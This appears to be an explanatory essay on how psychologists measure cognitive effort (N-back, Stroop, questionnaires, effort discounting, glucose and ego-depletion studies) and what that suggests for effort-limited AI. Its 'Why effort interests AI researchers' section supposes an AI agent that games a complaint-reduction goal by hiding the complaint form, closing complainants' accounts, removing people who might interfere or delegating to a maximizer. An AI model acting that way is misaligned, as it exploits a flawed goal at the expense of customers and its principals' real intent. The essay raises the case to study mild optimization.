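# How cognitive effort is measured in humans and what it suggests for effort-limited AI

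## What is cognitive effort, and why might it matter for AI?

Cognitive effort is the mental work people put into tasks they cannot do automatically, such as multiplying two-digit numbers or following an argument in a second language. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how much of it people exert, how it feels, and what people will give up to avoid it. Much recent research treats it the way economists treat labour, as a burden that a person weighs against a reward.

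The N-back task, a memory test, is a simple example. A person watches letters appear one at a time and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back version, the person only has to compare each letter with the one just before it. In the 3-back version, the person has to remember the last three letters in order and update the list with every new letter. If the letters are K, T, R, K, the second K is a match. If they are K, T, R, T, the second T is not a match, because the first T came only two places earlier. The second T still looks familiar, so the person has to resist answering "match".

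Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, gave this test to 25 adults aged 18 to 30. On a scale from 0 to 21, they rated the effort of the 1-back at 6.7 on average and that of the 3-back at 14.3. When offered $2 to repeat the 4-back, the average participant would give up $1.02 of it to do the 1-back instead. In a group aged 63 to 88, the average was $1.60. Some participants always chose the easy version, and some always chose the harder one.

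People will even accept pain to avoid cognitive effort. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* (Vogel, Savelson and colleagues, 2020), participants chose between an N-back task and painful heat on the forearm, each lasting 20 seconds. They chose the heat about 28% of the time, and more often as N rose. That share depends on the temperatures and N-back levels offered, so it doesn't show how people trade effort against pain in general.

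An option's effort cost is how much the effort it requires lowers its value to a person. For the younger adults offered $2 to do the 4-back, that cost was $1.02. Part of it may reflect a dislike of failing. Fleming, Robinson and Roiser (2023) point out in *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty* that higher levels of the N-back feel more effortful but are also harder to get right. Westbrook and colleagues paid participants for keeping up their effort, regardless of accuracy, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

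The N-back is hard because it draws on cognitive control, the ability to override habit and automatic responses to pursue a current goal. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau contrast controlled processing with automatic processing, such as keeping one's balance or the early stages of vision, which people do not experience as effortful.

The Stroop task puts the two in conflict. A person sees a colour word and has to name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the right answer is "green", but reading is so practised that "red" comes to mind first. People answer more slowly and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour from the ink.

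### Demand, exertion and feeling

Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* that researchers have no agreed definition of effort and no single marker for it. This is partly because the word covers several things. In *Conscious cognitive effort in cognitive control*, the philosopher Shepherd observes that some theorists treat effort as something a person does and others as something a person feels, and argues that the shared word may hide real disagreement.

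It helps to distinguish three terms. Task demand is how much processing a task objectively requires, for example how many items a person must hold in memory. Exerted effort is how much control the person applies, regardless of how it feels. Felt effort is the experience of the task as hard work, which is usually unpleasant. Exertion generally rises with demand, but *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) notes that people stop trying when the reward is too small or the task is too hard.

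Exertion can also change while demand stays fixed. In *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) had 20 volunteers do the same Stroop task in alternating runs, either "with maximum exertion" or "as relaxed as possible". When they had to name the ink colour and the word named a different colour, they took an average of 717 milliseconds in the maximum-exertion runs and 859 in the relaxed runs, with accuracy of 95.7% and 94.0%. They rated their effort at 6.7 and 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The sample is small, and every run included an instruction about effort, so the study doesn't show how hard people try without one. But the words and colours were of the same kind throughout, so the difference came from how the volunteers went about the task.

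In that experiment, the feeling of effort rose and fell with exertion, but difficulty, exertion and feeling do not always vary together. A badly blurred word is difficult to read, but trying harder helps little because the information is missing from the image. Westbrook and Braver (2015) use this example in *Cognitive effort* to distinguish difficulty from effort. A person may rate such a task as very difficult, meaning they are likely to fail, without rating it as effortful.

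By contrast, a chess player or programmer in a state of flow, meaning full immersion in an activity that matches their skill, may be doing something very demanding that hardly feels like work. In *A video-game-based method to induce states of high and low flow*, Joessel, Pichon and Bavelier (2023) had people play a shooting game at a difficulty level that matched their skill and at one three levels higher. Players tried about equally hard in both conditions but reported more flow at the matched level. That level was also easier, so lower demand probably explains some of the difference. Westbrook and Braver add that people in flow may be relying more on automatic processing, in which case the work needs less control than it appears to.

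Inzlicht and colleagues note that even a trivial, repetitive task can be effortful because people have to keep pulling their attention back to it. For this reason, Wagner and Eastwood (2025), in *The experience of mental effort during a continuous performance task*, ask people separately how much a task engages their mind and how much they have to push themselves. Someone watching a screen for a rare signal might say that the task hardly engages their mind but that they have to push themselves a great deal to do it.

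### Why effort interests AI researchers

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of complaints it receives. The company really wants satisfied customers, so the goal is slightly wrong. An agent that searches briefly will probably find ordinary solutions, such as faster replies or clearer bills, which serve both the stated goal and the real one. An agent that searches much harder for the plan with the fewest complaints will eventually find plans such as hiding the complaint form or closing the accounts of people who use it. These plans score better on the stated goal because they exploit the difference between that goal and the real one. A more powerful search can reach more of them.

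Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to do slightly better on it. The hope is that a mild agent would stick to ordinary plans, where a small error in the goal does little harm.

An obvious way to limit an agent's effort is satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best. The company might ask for fewer than ten complaints a month and give no credit for going lower. Whether this helps depends on what the threshold applies to. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1 to any month that meets the target and 0 to any other, and then picks the plan with the highest expected value. A plan that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected value of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. The agent is still maximizing, but now it maximizes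 the probability of meeting the target, which it can almost always raise further by, for example, adding safeguards or removing people who might interfere.

The designer could instead apply the threshold to the plan, so that the agent may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This satisficing goal allows mild behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Faster replies and clearer bills may well pass, but so does hiding the complaint form, and the rule doesn't favour the ordinary plan over the extreme one. If the agent thinks of the extreme plan first, it can stop there. It could also meet the threshold by handing the job to another program that does maximize.

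People seem to do better. An employee given the same instruction would usually make a few sensible improvements and move on. One plausible reason is that further thinking is tiresome. Some people therefore propose giving AI a similar aversion to effort, for instance through a compute penalty, where designers subtract from an agent's score, in training or in its objective, for the computation it uses.

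The proposal depends on several assumptions about people that may not hold. Employees may hold back for reasons that have little to do with effort, such as decency or fear of being fired. People do not always avoid effort, either. Inzlicht and colleagues point to mountaineers, who value a climb because it is hard, and to people who enjoy difficult thinking for its own sake. Saving effort also does not always mean avoiding extremes, since hiding a complaint form may take less work than improving a service.

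The reasoning effort setting in current AI models resembles a control on effort, since it changes how much a model reasons and acts before finishing. Its closest human equivalent is an instruction about how hard to try, like "as relaxed as possible" in the Stroop experiment. A model can work less at a low setting without counting work as a drawback.

### Where the cost might come from

If designers should copy effort cost, they need to know what it is in people. Many theories start with this cost and use it to explain behavior. One such theory uses the expected value of control (EVC), which is the expected payoff of applying a given amount of control minus the cost of applying it. A person who maximizes EVC does the 3-back when the pay is good enough and otherwise declines. Otto and colleagues observe that such cost–benefit accounts assume effort is costly but leave open where the cost comes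 from. There are three broad possibilities for its source.

Hard thinking may use up a physical resource. Westbrook and Braver discuss blood glucose as one candidate, as well as the related idea that a waste product builds up in the brain. If hard thinking does use up a resource, people's willingness to think hard should depend on what they have already done that day, and rest or food should restore it. The best-known claim of this type is ego depletion, which holds that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next.

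Alternatively, control may be costly because the capacity for it is limited, even though using it doesn't run anything down. In a kitchen with one oven, baking bread doesn't wear the oven out, but nobody can bake a cake until the bread is done. The bread therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up by using a resource on the present task. Otto and colleagues describe two limits that might constrain the mind in this way. Tasks that share the same mental representations are easier to learn, but they interfere with each other when a person attempts them together. The brain's wiring may also make some patterns of activity hard to reach and may mean that holding them takes a lot of energy. Either limit would make control costly even for someone fully rested. An opportunity cost would also depend on what else the person could be doing.

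The remaining possibility is that the cost is a signal the brain computes or learns, which may not closely track either fuel or lost opportunities. Shepherd contrasts two proposals. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that the feeling of effort comes from monitoring what else one could be doing, which would tie it fairly closely to opportunity cost. Carruthers and Williams reply that such monitoring would often take too much computation, and that evolution instead gave us a default cost for using control at all. Such a default could be right on average but wrong in a particular case, so someone with a free afternoon and plenty of energy might still find it hard to start a difficult book.

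These possibilities overlap. The brain may need a cost signal because its capacity is limited, in which case the dispute is about how closely the signal tracks the limit. Some measures of effort also fit more than one possibility. An information cost, for example, measures effort by how far a decision moves a person's probabilities from their defaults. Maramotti and colleagues began their Stroop model with a person who reads the word 65% of the time and names the ink 35% of the time. Shifting from that habit to always naming the ink has an information cost of log₂(1/0.35), or about 1.5 bits, compared with about 0.6 bits for always reading the word. The formula ranks naming the ink as more effortful, as expected, but it does not show whether those bits correspond to energy use, lost opportunities or only discomfort.

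The N-back results do not show which explanation is right either. People would give up money to avoid the 3-back if it burned fuel faster than the 1-back, left less room for daydreaming, or triggered a stronger built-in aversion.

For an AI designer, though, the three explanations have different implications. If human restraint comes from a stock that runs down, the nearest equivalent is a fixed allowance of computation, which an agent could use without restraint until it ran out. If restraint comes from real competition for a limited resource, an agent running on idle chips with no other work would have almost no reason to hold back, so it would be least restrained when it had the most computing power to spare. A signal that penalizes effort would give the designer more freedom, since the penalty could be set at any level whether or not computation was scarce. But an agent that learns such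 a penalty could also unlearn it. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which students and children who had earned rewards for demanding tasks later worked harder at unrelated ones. Rewarding an agent for solving hard problems might similarly reduce its reluctance to spend effort.

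## How is cognitive effort measured in people?

Testing these explanations requires measuring effort, which nobody can observe directly. An engineer can count the tokens, or pieces of text, that an AI model produces while working on a problem, but there is no equivalent count for human thinking. Halperin and Vigotsky (2024), in *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, therefore treat effort as a latent variable, meaning that researchers have to infer it from what they can observe.

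Researchers infer cognitive effort from people's own ratings, their choices between tasks, signals in the body and brain, and changes in performance when more is at stake. Ratings come closest to measuring felt effort, and choices come closest to measuring effort cost. Body and brain signals and performance changes relate more to exerted effort. All of these measures are also affected by things other than effort.

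### Ratings

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The effort item usually reads, "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?"

The questionnaire is quick, and effort ratings generally rise with task demand, but they can stop rising before demand does. In the N-back study by Westbrook and colleagues, younger adults gave average effort ratings of 15.5 for the 4-back, 15.7 for the 5-back and 15.6 for the 6-back. Across these levels, their ratings of mental demand rose from 16.4 to 18.4 and their accuracy kept falling. They may have been running out of room on the effort scale, which ended at 21, or they may have stopped trying harder at something they could not do, and the ratings are consistent with both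 explanations.

How people rate one quality of a task can also affect how they rate another. The same volunteers rated the physical demand of the 6-back at 6.3 and that of the 1-back at 2.6, although they pressed buttons at the same pace in both. Someone who dislikes a task may rate it higher on every scale.

The wording of an effort question also affects the answers. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation* (Scheffel and Gärtner, 2025) describes a study in which people managed their emotions by either reinterpreting a situation or accepting it. Their ratings of how hard they had tried did not differ between the two strategies, but their ratings of difficulty did. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, reports of the effort a task "required" tended to go with negative feelings, while reports of the effort people "gave" went with positive ones. On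 the NASA item, people rate how hard they *had* to work, which is closer to the effort a task required than to the effort they gave.

This wording matters for interpreting the largest test of whether mental effort feels bad. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies that used the NASA questionnaire, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including students, surgeons and fighter pilots in simulators. For each task, it compared the group's average effort rating with its average frustration rating, which came from the question "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" On a scale of 0 to 100, frustration was 0.85 points higher for every extra point of effort (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). A task rated 60 for effort would therefore score about 17 points higher on frustration than one rated 40.

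The link held for people with and without a university education, for repetitive and varied work, and for tasks with and without feedback. Of the 15 characteristics the team examined, only region made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America.

David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive, but their data support only the narrower claim that tasks requiring more effort tend to feel more unpleasant. People often fail most at the tasks that make them work hardest, and failing would frustrate them whether or not effort itself felt bad. The team checked whether ten features of the tasks and samples could explain the link between effort and unpleasantness, and it stayed about as strong, at 0.88. However, those features did not include task difficulty or failure rate.

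Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, make a similar objection, arguing that the effort item measures difficulty rather than how intensely people think. They add that it is unclear whether people had taken up any of the tasks on their own initiative. For such activities, theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite link, in which more effort goes with less negative feeling. David and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by suggesting that people enjoy chess because its rewards outweigh the unpleasantness of the effort. That is possible, but testing it would require ratings from people playing chess by choice.

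Frustration and effort are also different feelings. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, imagine someone who spends two hours failing to fix a laptop and finally slams it shut. The person is still frustrated but no longer feels effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants rated both effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at 0.46, so each accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Effort ratings tended to fall during the task while discomfort rose, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. A researcher who collected only effort ratings might have thought the task was becoming easier to bear.

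### Choices

Researchers can study people's aversion to mental effort through their choices, without asking how a task feels. In the demand selection task, which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2010, people repeatedly choose between two sources of problems, such as two decks of cards. Both decks might require people to judge whether some numbers are odd or even and whether others are above or below five. One deck makes them switch between these rules more often, and they have to discover this difference for themselves. According to Westbrook and colleagues, participants reliably avoided frequent switching, even when the researchers controlled for errors and time on the task.

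Effort discounting, the method of Westbrook and colleagues, measures how much money people will give up to avoid a harder task, whereas the demand selection task shows only which task they prefer. Participants first practise every level of the N-back, with the levels labelled by colour so that the numbers don't influence their choices. They then choose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. The offer for the 1-back rises each time they choose the harder level and falls each time they choose the 1-back. The first change is 50 cents, and each later change is half the one before. After six choices, the offer should be close to the amount at which the person has no preference between the two tasks. The researchers then pick one of the choices at random and have the participant carry it out for pay, which gives people a reason to choose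 honestly.

Suppose a person would be indifferent between $2.00 for the 3-back and $1.20 for the 1-back. Their choices would go like this, with amounts rounded to a tenth of a cent:

| Choice | 1-back offer | 3-back offer | Person picks | Change in 1-back offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.000 | $2.00 | 3-back | up $0.500 |
| 2 | $1.500 | $2.00 | 1-back | down $0.250 |
| 3 | $1.250 | $2.00 | 1-back | down $0.125 |
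| 4 | $1.125 | $2.00 | 3-back | up $0.063 |
| 5 | $1.188 | $2.00 | 3-back | up $0.031 |
| 6 | $1.219 | $2.00 | 1-back | down $0.016 |

The offer ends at $1.203, less than half a cent from the true value. The extra effort of the 3-back over the 1-back costs this person $2.00 − $1.20 = $0.80, or 40% of the $2.00 offer. This amount doesn't include the effort of the 1-back itself.

Halving the steps makes the procedure fast but sensitive to mistakes. If this person hit the wrong key on the first choice and took the 1-back for $1.00, the offer would fall to $0.50. The five remaining increases could only bring it back to $0.98, so the person would seem to have an effort cost of $1.02. Someone who pressed keys at random would end up near $1.00 on average and seem to give up half the money to avoid effort. A single figure is therefore weak evidence. The steady fall in value from one N-back level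 to the next is stronger evidence, because careless choices would not produce it.

Errors at the higher levels are harder to deal with. After Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for each person's accuracy and speed, each step up in N still lowered the value of the offer by 13 percentage points for younger adults and 21 for older ones. This adjustment accounts for how badly people did, but it may not remove the effect of their dislike of doing badly. In a follow-up experiment with 33 new participants, older adults tended to say that getting a high score mattered more to their choices than younger adults did. Once the researchers allowed for those answers, the age difference in effort cost was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.059). In *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, the researchers told participants that they would earn the bonus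 if they did their best and performed about as well as they had in practice, so even someone who had done poorly in practice could expect to be paid.

The original procedure also cannot detect a negative effort cost, because it never offers less money for the harder task than for the easier one. If a person finds the 1-back so dull that they would accept less money to do the 2-back, their effort cost appears to be about zero. Westbrook and colleagues suggest starting with equal offers and using the first choice to decide which offer to adjust. A later discounting study, *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, found a willingness to accept less money for a harder task among people who score high on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire about how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking.

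The method also works for other tasks. In the study *Make it worth it*, adolescents made six choices between learning four words for €2 and learning two words for a smaller amount.

A more direct approach is to ask people how much they would want to be paid for a task. Westbrook and colleagues mention a study in which participants said a fair wage was, on average, $1.89 for a task with frequent switching and $0.89 for one with less. They caution that saying effort is worth $1.89 is different from giving up $1.89 to avoid it.

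Wages can still help to show which part of a task people find effortful. Otto and colleagues describe an experiment in which people demanded wages for slightly different versions of the N-back, and resisting distractors was one of the parts for which they demanded more. The distractors include lures, such as the second T in K, T, R, T when the person is doing the 3-back. Lures can't fully explain the effort, though. In Westbrook and colleagues' version, the 1-back contained eight lures and the 4-back only three, yet people paid to avoid the 4-back.

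Money complicates all these measures because someone who cares little about two dollars will give them up easily. Vogel and colleagues avoided this by using painful heat instead of money. They adjusted the heat to each person's sensitivity, setting the strongest level at what they expected that person to rate 80 out of 100 for pain. They also set the speed of the letters so that everyone performed at a similar level on the 2-back. The 38 participants in the analysis then chose between heat and the N-back task, and immediately got what they chose. They faced every pairing of five heat levels and five N-back levels twice.

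The researchers used these choices to estimate how bad each N-back level was in terms of pain. The best-fitting formula was *V* = *kN*², where *V* is how aversive the task is and *k* is the person's sensitivity to effort, so the 4-back is four times as aversive as the 2-back. The exact curve depends on the assumption that the heat levels were evenly spaced in how bad they were.

Effort and pain may differ even though people will trade one against the other. When people chose between an N-back task and painful heat, they chose the N-back faster if the heat was more painful, but they didn't choose the heat any faster if the N-back was harder. This suggests that effort lacks the urgency of pain. Participants also saw their accuracy after each N-back, and it fell as N rose, so some of them may have taken the heat partly to avoid doing badly. Their choices also don't show how they felt. *Bumpy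 ride ahead* points out that studies of choices, facial muscles and skin responses didn't measure conscious experience, so they leave open whether people consciously experience upcoming effort as unpleasant.

### Signals from the body and brain

Researchers can record bodily signals while a person is working, without interrupting to ask questions. One popular signal is pupil size. David and colleagues cite experiments going back to the 1960s in which people's pupils widened as tasks became harder and also responded to rewards. Another popular signal is activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown.

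Neither signal is specific to effort. Scheffel and Gärtner note that emotional arousal and general mental load can affect both. They also describe an experiment in which the frowning muscle became more active when people tried to regulate their response to neutral material. A frown during a hard task could therefore reflect control as well as displeasure.

Cardiovascular reactivity, the change in heart activity and blood pressure from a resting level, has better evidence as a measure of exerted effort. David and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Richter and colleagues that gave people an easy, moderate, hard or impossible task. Reactivity rose from easy to hard but was low when the task was impossible. This makes sense if reactivity follows exertion and people stop trying when they have no chance of succeeding, whereas a measure of difficulty would have been highest for the impossible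 task.

People can exert different amounts of effort on the same task for many reasons. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025) reviews 25 years of research in which moods and emotional cues changed people's cardiovascular response. Gendolla argues that this happens because people use their feelings to judge how demanding a task is. If so, the changes in exertion are real, but a researcher who saw only the cardiovascular data might attribute them to the task. Cardiovascular response is also a poor measure of effort cost. Someone who loves chess and someone who hates it might show the same response during a game but want very different wages for playing.

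Brain recordings are similarly hard to interpret. Frontal theta is a rhythm of about four to eight cycles per second that electrodes pick up over the front of the head, and it tends to grow stronger when a task requires more control. Brain scans often show more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes whose exact function is disputed. Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, list this region among those involved in weighing effort and among those people use to monitor their own thinking. More activity there during a harder task may mean that a person is working harder or only that they are noticing more mistakes.

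Yoshida and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from 36 young adults as they accepted or turned down offers. Each offer showed how many points a person could win and how many dots they would have to count. About 260 milliseconds after an offer appeared, a computer program could begin to predict from the recordings whether the person would accept. Information about the reward appeared in the recordings before information about the effort. These signals concern a decision about future work, so they don't measure how hard anyone tried.

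The study also shows how easily effort gets mixed up with failure. The researchers modelled the value of an offer as

*V* = *k* + *αR* + *βE* + *γRE*,

where *R* is the reward, *E* is the difficulty level and *k* is the person's general readiness to accept. The chance of accepting is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*V*)), where the *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The researchers call *β* effort sensitivity, and it is usually negative. But participants won points only if they correctly said, within four seconds, whether the number of dots was odd or even. People probably make more mistakes with 15 dots than with three. A negative *β* could mean that they dislike counting, that they expect to get it wrong, or both.

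### Performance under incentives

If people do better on the same task when the pay is higher, they have probably put in more effort. Otto and colleagues report that larger rewards often improve performance on tasks that require cognitive control. But people respond less to the pay when extra effort is unlikely to earn it. Experimenters can also use instructions instead of money, as Maramotti and colleagues did in a Stroop experiment.

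Halperin and Vigotsky explain why performance can be a misleading measure of effort. A person may work hard in the wrong way and gain nothing. Someone at the limit of their ability cannot improve by trying harder, and someone with more training needs less effort to get the same result.

Skill also affects how much people respond to pay. In a simple model, suppose each unit of effort *e* raises the chance of a correct answer by *b*, a correct answer pays *r*, and effort costs *ke*²/2. The expected gain from effort, *rbe* − *ke*²/2, is highest when *e* = *rb*/*k*, which raises the chance of a correct answer by *be* = *rb*²/*k*. If two people have the same effort cost *k* but one improves twice as much per unit of effort, that person will exert twice as much effort and improve four times as much overall. A researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that this person minded effort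 less. Someone who cared more about the money would also improve more.

### When the context changes

Ratings and choices can change even when the task stays the same. Otto and colleagues cite several studies in which a task's setting, or the other options people were considering, systematically shifted how people rated its demands or chose between levels.

The size of the reward is one such influence. In their follow-up experiment, Westbrook and colleagues offered some payments of $1 and others of $5. On average, participants gave up $0.40 of the $1 to avoid the 3-back and $1.93 of the $5. Both amounts are about 40% of the offer, but the second is nearly five times as many dollars. An effort cost in dollars therefore means little unless the size of the offer is also known.

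Emotional state also matters. Scheffel and Gärtner report that people in a bad mood often find mental tasks more effortful, and that in one study acute stress made people avoid demanding tasks more. Interest may have the reverse effect. Holton and Holton imagine a familiar case in which a reader starts a difficult book for a book club and has to resist turning on the television, but half an hour later can hardly put the book down.

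Such shifts are expected if effort cost is an opportunity cost, so they don't always mean the measure is faulty. To tell whether a shift is a fault, researchers have to change one part of the context at a time and see whether the cost moves in the direction a theory predicts.

### Why the measures disagree

People's ratings of effort and their choices about it can lead to different conclusions. In *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making in young women*, patients with anorexia nervosa were generally more accurate on the N-back than the comparison group, but they rated it as more frustrating and found the 4-back especially demanding. When they chose between tasks for money, however, they gave up no more money than the comparison group to avoid harder tasks.

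One reason the measures can disagree is that they concern different things. A person can find a task very frustrating and still think two dollars is good pay for it. The measures also differ in timing, since choices depend on what people expect, pupils respond during the task, and questionnaires rely on memory. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 15 may be another's 10, whereas a dollar is the same amount for everyone, even if they don't value it equally. This may be why effort discounting predicted Need for Cognition in the first study by Westbrook and colleagues while the NASA ratings did not, although discounting explained only about 10% of the variation.

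David and colleagues note that people's results on different effort-based choice tasks also correlate only weakly. For one thing, the tasks differ in how much people know when they choose. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* classifies effort discounting as an explicit measure, because people know both the workload and the pay before they choose. In the demand selection task, some people may never notice that one deck is harder.

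Researchers measuring effort have to rule out other reasons for avoiding a task. Delay is the simplest to rule out. Both options should take the same time, or people may give up money just to finish sooner. This matters because Westbrook and colleagues found that people who gave up more to avoid effort also tended to give up more to avoid waiting.

Researchers can deal with errors by adjusting the task so that everyone is about equally accurate, and by paying people for trying rather than for being right. They can separate effort from difficulty by adding a task like reading badly blurred words. If people avoid the blurred words as much as the 3-back memory task, they may dislike failing more than working. To account for boredom, researchers can let people choose the harder task for less money, and can use Wagner and Eastwood's separate questions about engagement and having to push oneself.

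Even then, a choice can show that people want to avoid a task without showing that they would have worked harder on it. To show that, researchers need evidence of exertion from the same people, such as cardiovascular reactivity that rises with demand and drops when success is impossible, or performance that improves with pay. Westbrook and colleagues kept the time equal, paid participants regardless of accuracy and collected both ratings and choices, but they didn't measure exertion separately and couldn't detect a preference for harder work.

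## Does hard thinking use up something in the brain?

If hard thinking uses up a physical supply, researchers should be able to identify that supply, measure its fall during hard thinking, and restore people's performance by refilling it. The most famous attempt to do this focused on glucose, the blood sugar that is the brain's main fuel.

### Sugar as the fuel of self-control

In *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source*, Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues (2007) reported nine studies to support the claims that an act of self-control lowers blood glucose, that people with low glucose after one such act do worse on the next, and that a sugary drink between the two tasks removes the impairment.

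In the first study, people who had not eaten for three hours watched a film while common words appeared in a corner of the screen. Half of them had to avoid looking at the words, which takes self-control, and the rest had no such instruction. The researchers reported that blood glucose fell in the group that had to ignore the words. In four later studies, people who had not fasted had their blood glucose measured before and after a self-control task, then did a second task. The last three studies compared a drink containing glucose with one sweetened with Splenda, a sugar substitute.

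Kurzban (2010), in *Does the Brain Consume Additional Glucose During Self-Control Tasks?*, doubted that such short tasks could use enough fuel to matter. The whole brain burns about a quarter of a food calorie per minute, or 1.25 calories in five minutes. Even if self-control raised the whole brain's consumption by 10%, far more than the evidence suggests, a five-minute task would use only an extra 0.125 calories, less than a tenth of the calories in a Tic Tac. A packet of Splenda contains about three calories because of its added carbohydrate, so even the drink sweetened with Splenda instead of sugar could have replaced the extra fuel many times over. Vigorous exercise uses far more glucose than any of these tasks, yet people often do better on tests like the Stroop task after exercising.

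Kurzban also asked for the raw data, but Gailliot told him that the file for the first study was corrupted, so Kurzban could not check the one reported fall in glucose. In the four studies without fasting, average glucose did not differ significantly before and after the task. However, these studies had only about 12 to 24 people each, and the meters had a typical error of about 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, so the studies could have missed a small fall.

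The original team had argued that people who have eaten recently may still be absorbing sugar, which would hide any drop in glucose. Kurzban replied that, if so, the change in glucose would be a poor predictor of performance, although the team had used it as one. Most self-control experiments also don't ask people to fast. If glucose falls only in hungry people, the drop can't explain why others do worse on a second task.

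There is some evidence that blood glucose falls during mental effort in people who have fasted. Kurzban describes a 2009 study by Dvorak and Simons in which 180 people watched a funny video and a disgusting one. Glucose fell from 97 to 92 in those who had to suppress their emotions and from 98 to 95 in the others. But blood glucose depends on the whole body, and suppressing disgust may affect much more than the brain. An earlier study avoided this problem by comparing glucose in the blood entering the brain with glucose in the blood leaving it. The difference, which shows how much glucose the brain removes, did not change when people did a demanding card-sorting task for ten minutes.

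### Tasting sugar without swallowing it

Experiments in which people only tasted sugar posed another difficulty for the fuel explanation. In *The Gargle Effect*, Sanders, Shirk and colleagues (2012) first had 51 students cross out the letter "e" on a page according to a complicated rule. The students then did the Stroop task while rinsing their mouths with lemonade, without swallowing it. When the word and the ink colour conflicted, students given glucose lemonade responded in 840 milliseconds on average, compared with 925 for those given Splenda lemonade. The two groups did not differ when the word and colour matched.

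Glucose takes at least ten minutes to reach the brain after a person swallows it, so it could not have fuelled these responses. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the taste activates brain areas involved in reward and in selecting actions. Kurzban points to a similar result in sport, where cyclists performed better after rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink, while an infusion of glucose into the blood did not help. In his view, glucose works more like information than fuel. An animal that detects a shortage of food may reasonably turn its attention to finding some long before its brain is short of energy.

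The rinsing result is only modest evidence, with 51 participants and a *p*-value of 0.038. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Many experiments on sugar and self-control had *p*-values only a little below 0.05.

*The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2016) examined this pattern across 19 articles, which included both drinking and rinsing experiments. Its method, *p*-curve analysis, uses only the significant results. If there is no real effect, a significant *p*-value is as likely to fall between 0.025 and 0.05 as below 0.025. A real effect should make the smaller values more common, because it sometimes produces very strong results.

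Of the 38 results in the analysis, 28 were significant. Fourteen of those had *p*-values below 0.025 and fourteen had values above it, the even split that chance alone would tend to produce. If the effect were real and each study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it, about 20 of the 28 should have been below 0.025. Removing the rinsing experiments did not strengthen the evidence for an effect.

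An even split suggests that researchers or journals selected the significant results, and that the published results are weak evidence for any effect of sugar on self-control, though it can't prove that every one of these effects is false. The fuel explanation is doubtful whether or not rinsing helps. If rinsing helps, sugar can improve self-control without supplying energy. If it doesn't, the rinsing studies are false positives, and the drinking studies look no more reliable.

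The brain does need glucose. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, note that abnormally low blood sugar impairs attention and working memory, and that even briefly interrupting the brain's supply can cause seizures or loss of consciousness. But the effects of glucose are not specific to self-control. According to *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy*, extra glucose has also improved memory and attention, and there is no good evidence that self-control needs more glucose than other kinds of thinking. A shortage severe enough to impair all kinds of thinking would not explain why people find the 3-back tiring and watching television easy.

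### Does self-control run down?

The theory of ego depletion does not depend on glucose. Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory in 1998, nine years before the sugar studies, without specifying what the limited resource was. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version. Both then do the same second task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

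For a long time the evidence looked strong. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 means a random person from the self-control group has about a 67% chance of doing worse than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

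But a meta-analysis reflects the biases of the studies it includes. If experiments that find depletion are more likely to be published, the average will be too high. Researchers therefore began to run the same experiment in many laboratories, committing to publish whatever they found. The Association for Psychological Science described the first large attempt, published in 2016, in *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. In that attempt, 24 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and failed to reproduce the effect, with an estimate of *d* = 0.04. *Discover* magazine reported that only one laboratory had predicted a null result.

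The procedure ran entirely on a computer, and critics objected that it was a poor test of the theory. The organizers told Discover that they had chosen it on Baumeister's recommendation. But in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says they turned down the procedures he first suggested because they wanted something short and easy to run everywhere, so he passed along a computer task he knew nothing about. In his view, they then used a cut-down version that barely depleted anyone.

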